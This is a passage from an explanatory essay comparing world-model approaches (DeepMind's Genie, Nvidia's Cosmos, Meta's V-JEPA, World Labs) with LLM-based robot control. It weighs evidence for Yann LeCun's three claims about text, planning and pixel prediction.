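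Parker-Holder and Fruchter reply that Genie 3's consistency is "an emergent capability", meaning it arose from training without a built-in 3D scene. They point to a generated temple where the trees beside a building stay the same as they go in and out of view. They also argue that drawing each frame afresh makes worlds "far more dynamic and rich" than methods that need an explicit 3D representation, such as Gaussian splats.

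The evidence so far partly supports DeepMind. Willison notes in *Genie 2* that in late 2024 a Minecraft imitation called Oasis lost the player's location whenever they looked straight up or down. Genie 2 could redraw some things that had left the view, and Genie 3 could do so after a minute. If consistency keeps improving with training, the lack of a stored scene may stop mattering for many uses. But Genie 4's listed limits still include drifting objects, and 凤凰网 reports that it generates frames from a rolling window and that users can't re-enter a world after the session ends.

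Genie has the advantage if the user kicks the chair over, because it can just draw the chair falling, while Marble needs a physics engine and somebody to supply the chair's weight. World Labs has also moved some way towards DeepMind's approach. Its RTFM and Atlas models work from earlier images tied to positions in space, which provide much less structure than a full 3D scene but more than a sequence of frames. The companies now disagree mainly about how much structure to build into their models.

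Some errors in a simulated world harm an agent's training more than others. Changes in lighting or layout between attempts do little harm, and World Labs introduces them on purpose. A chair that vanishes during an attempt is much worse, because the robot could learn that objects cease to exist when it turns around. In one of Genie 2's outtakes, a ghost appears in a garden although the player has done nothing.

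### What agents have done in Genie's worlds

DeepMind has used its SIMA agents to test each model since Genie 2. SIMA follows instructions in everyday language in 3D games, using a keyboard and mouse. In a world that Genie 2 made from one image, SIMA opened a red door and a blue door on request. It also walked behind a house, which also tested whether Genie 2 could invent the back of the house. In each Genie 3 world, SIMA pursued a set of goals, and Genie 3 received only SIMA's movements, not the goals. The Genie 2 and Genie 3 announcements show successful examples but give no success rates.

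SIMA 2, which DeepMind introduced in November 2025, uses Gemini to reason about what to do. The first SIMA completed 31% of complex tasks in video games, compared with 71% for people, and DeepMind reported that SIMA 2 roughly doubled its predecessor's rate. Those results came from games that people had built, but DeepMind reported that SIMA 2 could also get its bearings, follow instructions and take sensible steps towards a goal in new worlds generated by Genie 3.

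SIMA 2 can also practise without human demonstrations. Gemini sets a task and estimates how well the agent did, and the agent then trains on its own attempts. DeepMind has run this loop in Genie worlds as well as in games. With AI models supplying the world, the task and the score, the loop is the closest thing yet to the unlimited curriculum, but the models' mistakes can reinforce each other. If Genie shows a door swinging open when the agent has only walked up to it, Gemini may record a success, and the agent will then learn that walking up to a door opens it. A convincing test of generated worlds would train one agent in them and another for just as long in ordinary games, then compare the two on a real robot.

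Genie 4 makes this harder in one respect. Its Gemini helper tries to steer events towards what the prompt describes. That is useful for telling a story but not for training an agent, because the world should let the agent fail. In one of DeepMind's examples, the prompt describes a robot arm that dispenses liquid into a laboratory plate, "triggering tiny electric sparks". A model that produces sparks because the prompt mentions them is following instructions, not predicting what a pipette does. In DeepMind's early robotics experiment, Gemini 4 Argon writes a detailed plan and passes each step to Genie 4 as a caption. The captions describe what should happen, but controlling a robot requires predicting what will happen if its motors turn by a certain amount.

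Cost is another obstacle to endless training. Google charges developers about $6.05 for a minute of Genie 4, or $363 an hour, according to 凤凰网. At that price, 10,000 hours of practice would cost about $3.6 million, though DeepMind presumably pays much less to run its own model. The picture also takes 0.2 to 0.5 seconds to respond to a key press over a good connection, which is slow for practising anything that depends on quick reactions.

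The most practical use so far is in driving. In February 2026 Waymo, Google's sister company, announced a simulator based on Genie 3 that lets its driving software practice for events too rare or dangerous to practice on real roads, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. Waymo adapted the model to generate lidar readings, which measure distance with lasers, as well as camera images. This weakens the criticism that Genie has only learned how things look, although much of the adapted model's ability to represent distance may come from the extra training on Waymo's data.

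### Nvidia Cosmos

Nvidia designed Cosmos for robots and cars from the beginning. Its January 2025 paper, *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI*, describes a general model that other companies can download and train further on footage from their own machines. The basic prediction is:

x̂ₜ₊₁ = W(x₀, …, xₜ, cₜ)

The model W predicts the next observation from the video so far, x₀ to xₜ, and a "perturbation", cₜ, which could be a robot's movement or a description in words. Like Genie, it generates images from earlier images and keeps no separate record of the state.

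Nvidia started with 20 million hours of video and cut it down to about 100 million short clips. Of these, 20% showed natural scenes, 16% showed hands and object handling, 16% showed movement through spaces, and 11% showed driving. Nvidia chose this mixture to show how things move and respond to touch, and filtered out footage with little information about either.

Cosmos now has three main types of model:

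- **Predict** generates video of what might happen next.
- **Transfer** turns a rough simulation into realistic video.
- **Reason** is a vision-language model that answers questions about physical situations. It can suggest what a robot should do next, or reject generated clips that look physically wrong.

Transfer shows most clearly why a robotics or car company would want simulated worlds. An engineer sets up a street with a pedestrian in an ordinary simulator and exports outlines and a map of distances. Transfer turns these into realistic video of the same street at noon, at night or in heavy rain. The pedestrian stays where the engineer put them, so every version comes with a correct label and nobody has to mark up the footage by hand. The simulator keeps track of the scene's state and Transfer supplies its appearance, much as World Labs recommends.

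In October 2025 Nvidia released version 2.5, trained on 200 million clips. A single Predict model now accepts text, images or video, and Transfer is less than a third of its former size.

Some evidence suggests that the approach helps robots. In March 2025 Nvidia reported that a pipeline based on Cosmos and its Omniverse simulation software had produced 780,000 examples of robot movements in 11 hours, equivalent to 6,500 hours of human demonstrations. Adding them to real data improved the performance of its GR00T N1 robot model by 40% over real data alone. The comparison shows that synthetic data was useful, but it doesn't separate the contribution of Cosmos from that of ordinary simulation.

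*DreamGen*, a 2025 paper from Nvidia researchers and colleagues, tests generated video more directly. The researchers trained video generators on footage of a robot, used them to generate videos of it doing new things, and inferred the robot's movements from those videos. One version did this with a latent action model like the first Genie's. A humanoid robot trained on the results performed 22 new behaviours, although the human demonstrations had covered only picking something up and putting it down. The generator must therefore have supplied useful information about movement that was not in the demonstrations.

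Nvidia acknowledged in a January 2025 paper that its models can lose track of objects and get the physics of contact wrong. Gripping a cup depends most on that physics, so a company that trains robots in generated worlds still has to check the results on a real machine.

Nvidia also has a commercial interest in world models. It trained the first Cosmos models on a cluster of 10,000 of its H100 chips for three months. It gives the models away, but customers need chips to generate the video, train their robots on it and often run the finished robots. Nvidia will therefore earn money from the effort to build world models even if the robots improve only a little.

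## Whether the labs have conceded LeCun's argument

A company can build a world model without accepting LeCun's view, and he doesn't treat the present enthusiasm as a victory. "World model is quickly becoming a buzzword," he said on a podcast, according to the Associated Press in *'Godmother of AI' and tech entrepreneurs draw investors by pivoting from chatbots* (2026). Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, similarly thinks the phrase now stands for everything current AI lacks, 蒋 (2026) reports in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*. She also thinks nobody knows whether an internal model of physical reality would bring general intelligence. It is more useful to ask who accepts each of LeCun's three claims.

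### Claim 1: is text enough?

The literal claim that text alone is not enough is true, but not very interesting because almost everyone agrees with it. Li says so, and Hassabis said in 2025 that a truly general AI "clearly needs to understand the physical world", according to TechTalks' *Why generative world models aren't ready for real-world applications*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all train their main models on images as well as text. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on an MIT website, still uses the term "LLMs" for agents like Claude but notes that they have grown beyond text.

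LeCun's claim is stronger. In *AI for the Real World*, an interview with Gamble, he asked whether today's models will lead to human-level intelligence and answered, "Absolutely no."

The best evidence against LeCun comes from mathematics. De Toffoli and Duede list the year's results in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. In May 2026 AI disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years. OpenAI released a proof of the Navier–Stokes problem in September and hundreds of further solutions in October. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. The organisations behind the proof-checking language Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the proof the next day (Landymore 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

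Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for decades, thinks the methods behind that proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). The argument could extend to robots, since a computer can easily check whether a simulated dish is in the rack. Models learned to do advanced mathematics without first learning to clear a table, which counts against Li's idea that spatial intelligence is the scaffolding for all thought.

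The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of LLMs, replies in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026) that Alpöge guided Claude for months and that the result isn't AGI. LeCun has a better reply. He told Gamble that code and mathematics are exceptions, because in those fields manipulating symbols is itself a way of reasoning. That is plausible, but it would let him explain away almost any success on a computer. His prediction about everyday life is easier to test. He said LLMs are "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of their actions and will never manage ordinary tasks that need common sense and planning.

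One way to check is to have the models control a robot. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then tried the task in ten new scenes, each with a different room, lighting and layout. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 test episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

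Success varied widely from task to task, which the totals don't show. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Like every other model, it also walked to its goal every time. Those four tasks account for 40 of its 61 successes, and it succeeded in only 21 of 60 episodes on the rest. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no model ended an episode with any laundry in the washing machine.

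LeCun often asks why AI can win the mathematical olympiad but can't clear the dinner table. On this evidence it still can't clear the table, but "completely incapable" is hard to reconcile with a model that fits a part correctly in ten out of ten unfamiliar scenes.

Results on real robots are improving quickly. The robotics company XDOF tests models on two-armed robots, with 16 tasks and 30 attempts at each. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time. The newer model tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier valid attempts. The robot-testing company Playground now ranks LLMs first and second in its index, ahead of every dedicated robot-control model. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) also reports that most real-robot tasks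 remain unsolved.

Speed is a serious problem. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) report in *Claude plays robotics* that Anthropic's researchers had to pause the simulator while the models thought. Controlling a legged robot's joints in real time takes about 83 commands a second, and the models managed fewer than one every two seconds. Roboticists disagree about how much this matters. Williams (2026) interviewed two of them for *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich thinks one large model could handle both reasoning and movement, but Zeyu Shen of Princeton said Astra reacts too slowly to sudden changes and is far too big to run on board a robot.

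This evidence doesn't show that text is enough, since these models were also trained on many images. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis also wouldn't show that a model can do physical tasks in a kitchen. But LeCun's stronger claim, that models of this kind are a dead end for physical tasks, looks much less plausible than it did a year ago.

### Claim 2: does planning need a world model?

DeepMind was planning with learned models before LeCun published his 2022 position paper, so it can hardly be conceding this point now. Its MuZero system of 2019 learned to predict what mattered for choosing a move, then searched through possible moves in Go, chess, shogi and Atari games. It did not have to reconstruct an image of the board or screen, so its design was also close to claim 3. In 2025 DeepMind's Dreamer 4 practised Minecraft inside a learned model of the game and occasionally found diamonds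 without having practised in the game itself.

Whether a general agent must have a world model is a harder question. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that it must, under certain assumptions. All four authors work at DeepMind. They assume that:

- the environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see everything about the current one;
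- the rules don't change, and the agent can get from any state to any other;
- the agent can pursue any goal made of up to n steps, and succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent would.

So an agent with δ = 0.1 succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent. The theorem concerns P, the true probability that an action in one state leads to a particular next state. Anyone who can see how the agent would act on enough different goals can work out an estimate, P̂, whose error has a limit:

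|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The proof relies on giving the agent choices. Suppose a robot can push a cup, sometimes knocking it over, and can stand it up again. Its goal is to push the cup 100 times, and its first action commits it to knocking the cup over either at most 30 times or more than 30 times. A competent robot picks the more likely outcome. Repeating this with other thresholds shows where the robot's choice switches, which gives a rough estimate of how often a push knocks the cup over. If the true probability is one half and δ is 0.1, the formula limits the error to about 7.5 percentage points for goals of 101 steps and 2.4 points for goals of 1,001 steps.

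Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent whose goals concern only the immediate result of its next action needs no such model. They tested their method on an agent in a small artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, which violated their assumptions, but they still recovered a fairly accurate model of the environment.

The theorem supports LeCun's view that a machine must learn how the world works, but gives much less support to his view that it needs a separate module to do so. An LLM that could reliably carry out long plans would contain a world model even if nobody had designed one into it. Richens and colleagues note that they prove only that the model exists, not that the agent uses it to plan.

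The theorem's assumptions also don't hold in most kitchens, because a robot can't see inside a closed cupboard or restore a cup it has smashed. A follow-up paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to agents that can't see everything. But the theorem still doesn't apply to agents that fail, such as the LLMs in the humanoid test, none of which could load the washing machine.

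A model can also seem competent without having a good picture of its world. 蒋 describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxis. It gave sensible routes but did very badly when it had to make a detour. That was a small model trained on one kind of data, so its failure is only weak evidence about GPT-6.2 Astra, but it shows why a good test should include goals that differ from the ones in training.

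In DeepMind's early robotics experiment, Gemini 4 Argon makes the plan and Genie 4 illustrates it. In LeCun's design, the world model would test the plan before the robot acted. If a plan had the robot put a full cup down on its side, LeCun's planner ought to predict the spill and try something else, while Genie might just draw the cup lying there. DeepMind presents the experiment as a way to create simulations for robots, and the company could add a checking step later. For now, the experiment suggests that DeepMind is content to let an LLM plan.

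### Claim 3: are pixels the wrong target?

World Labs, DeepMind, Nvidia and OpenAI all build models that generate images, so none of them has accepted claim 3. When OpenAI introduced its video generator Sora in 2024 as a step towards simulating the world, LeCun called the approach "wasteful and doomed to failure", according to The Decoder's *Meta's chief AI researcher says OpenAI's "world simulator" Sora is a dead end*. Hassabis, by contrast, wants an "omni-model" that handles language, video and world simulation together, TechTalks reports. World Labs also hopes for a single model that can render images, produce accurate structure and plan actions. The public argument in December 2025 in which Hassabis called LeCun "just plain incorrect" was about whether human intelligence is general, not whether to predict pixels.

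LeCun is right that a model can generate realistic video despite a poor grasp of physics. Saman Motamed, Robert Geirhos and colleagues, some of them at DeepMind, published a test of this called Physics-IQ in January 2025. They filmed 66 physical events, such as one object knocking over another, twice each from three angles. They gave video generators the start of each event and had them generate the next five seconds. They then compared where, when and how much things moved in the generated and real videos. A score of 100 meant the generated video differed from the real one no more than two real takes differed from each other. The best model scored 29.5. Sora scored 10, although its videos were the hardest to tell from real ones.

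Bingyi Kang and colleagues (2024) looked for the cause by training video generators on simulated balls that rolled, collided or flew through the air. The models were nearly perfect at speeds within their training range. Outside that range their errors were about ten times larger, and more data and bigger models didn't fix this. One model trained only on red balls and blue squares turned a blue ball into a square. The models seem to have copied the most similar example instead of learning the law of motion.

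These failures don't prove that pixels are the problem. Kang and colleagues didn't train a JEPA on the same balls, and it might have failed too. Video generators have also improved. By April 2025 the company Sand AI had reported a Physics-IQ score of 56 for its MAGI-1 model, nearly twice the previous best. Both tests are old enough that we can learn little about Genie 4 from their original scores.

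In February 2025, Quentin Garrido, LeCun and colleagues compared the approaches more directly by showing models pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. A V-JEPA model, which predicts latent representations of video, picked out the impossible one 98% of the time on one test. A model trained to predict pixels did little better than chance, as did the multimodal LLMs they tried. LeCun still cites this ability. He told a Paris audience in July 2026 that AMI's video models can spot impossible events, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* (2026). But on a harder version of the test, which Meta released in June 2025, most models, including Meta's newer V-JEPA 2, were close to chance, while people were nearly perfect.

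The strongest evidence for claim 3 comes from using V-JEPA 2 to control robot arms. Meta trained it on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. To choose a movement, the system predicted the latent representation that each of hundreds of possible movements would lead to, and picked the movement whose result was closest to the representation of a goal photograph. In two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data, the system picked up and placed a cup in 80% of attempts and a box in 65%.

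In one of the laboratories, Meta compared it with a version of Nvidia's Cosmos trained on the same robot data:

| | Time to plan one action | Cup picked up and placed | Box picked up and placed |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 16 seconds | 80% | 50% |
| Cosmos | 4 minutes | 0% | 0% |

LeCun would predict this, since a system that doesn't have to generate every frame can evaluate more options. But Meta ran only ten trials of each task, and it was comparing its own model with a rival's. Cosmos was also so slow that it evaluated only a tenth as many movements at a time. And people did part of the planning for the robot by supplying photographs of the intermediate goals, such as the robot holding the cup. Meta's V-JEPA 2.1, released in March 2026, raised the success rate for grasping by another 20 percentage points.

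The evidence favours latent prediction over generating video for choosing a robot's next movement, but it doesn't show that LeCun's approach beats an LLM. GPT-6.2 Astra can already tie a knot with two robot arms, a much harder task than moving a cup, although it has had far more training of other kinds.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic are doing

OpenAI took an early interest in world models, but pursued them through video generation, an approach LeCun rejects. In its 2024 report on Sora, it called larger video generators a promising path towards general simulators of the physical world. Its best robot results since then have come from its general-purpose GPT models. 量子位 reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly praised GPT-6.2 Astra's performance in robotics after the XDOF test.

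Anthropic's robotics research is even further from LeCun's approach, because it tests whether the strengths of language models carry over to robots. In July 2026 Berman and colleagues connected Claude and rival models to simulated arms and legged robots, and to a real four-legged robot. When the models directly controlled an arm in a simulated kitchen, the best completed 5.5% of the tasks. No model could get a collapsed humanoid to stand up. The models did much better when they could give instructions to a pretrained policy that handled the detailed movements.

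LeCun could fairly point out that the LLMs needed another network to handle the physics. But that network doesn't have to be a world model, because a policy can turn camera images straight into movements without predicting their results. Berman and colleagues expect future models to improve and don't propose replacing the LLM.

### Other reasons to build world models

Companies have good reasons to build world models even if they think LeCun is wrong. DeepMind has long trained agents in games and wants more games to train them in. TechTalks reports that Hassabis also expects the technology to lead to better games and to a new kind of entertainment between games and film.

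World models appeal to robotics companies because robot training data is limited. People can record good demonstrations by steering a robot by hand, but Gamble points out that the supply depends on how many robots a company owns and how many hours skilled operators can work. What a model learns from one robot's movements also transfers poorly to a robot with a different body. A world model can learn from ordinary video how a cup falls, and this can help many kinds of robot because the cup falls the same way whichever robot drops it.

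Some researchers have stopped working on language models. Louis Castricato gave up a doctorate at Brown University after more than seven years of studying LLMs and founded Overworld, which builds video game worlds. He told the Associated Press that fundamental research on LLMs was essentially over and that only applications remained. His claim is about where researchers can still make discoveries, so someone could agree with it and still believe that LLMs will reach human-level intelligence.

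A company that accepted LeCun's argument would put less effort into LLMs. Meta, which employed him for 12 years, put more into them. The Next Web reports that, by LeCun's account, Mark Zuckerberg supported his research, but Meta spent 2025 trying to catch up with its rivals on language models because its leaders believed scale alone would produce human-level AI. Google has kept Gemini at the centre of its work and now uses it to help run Genie.
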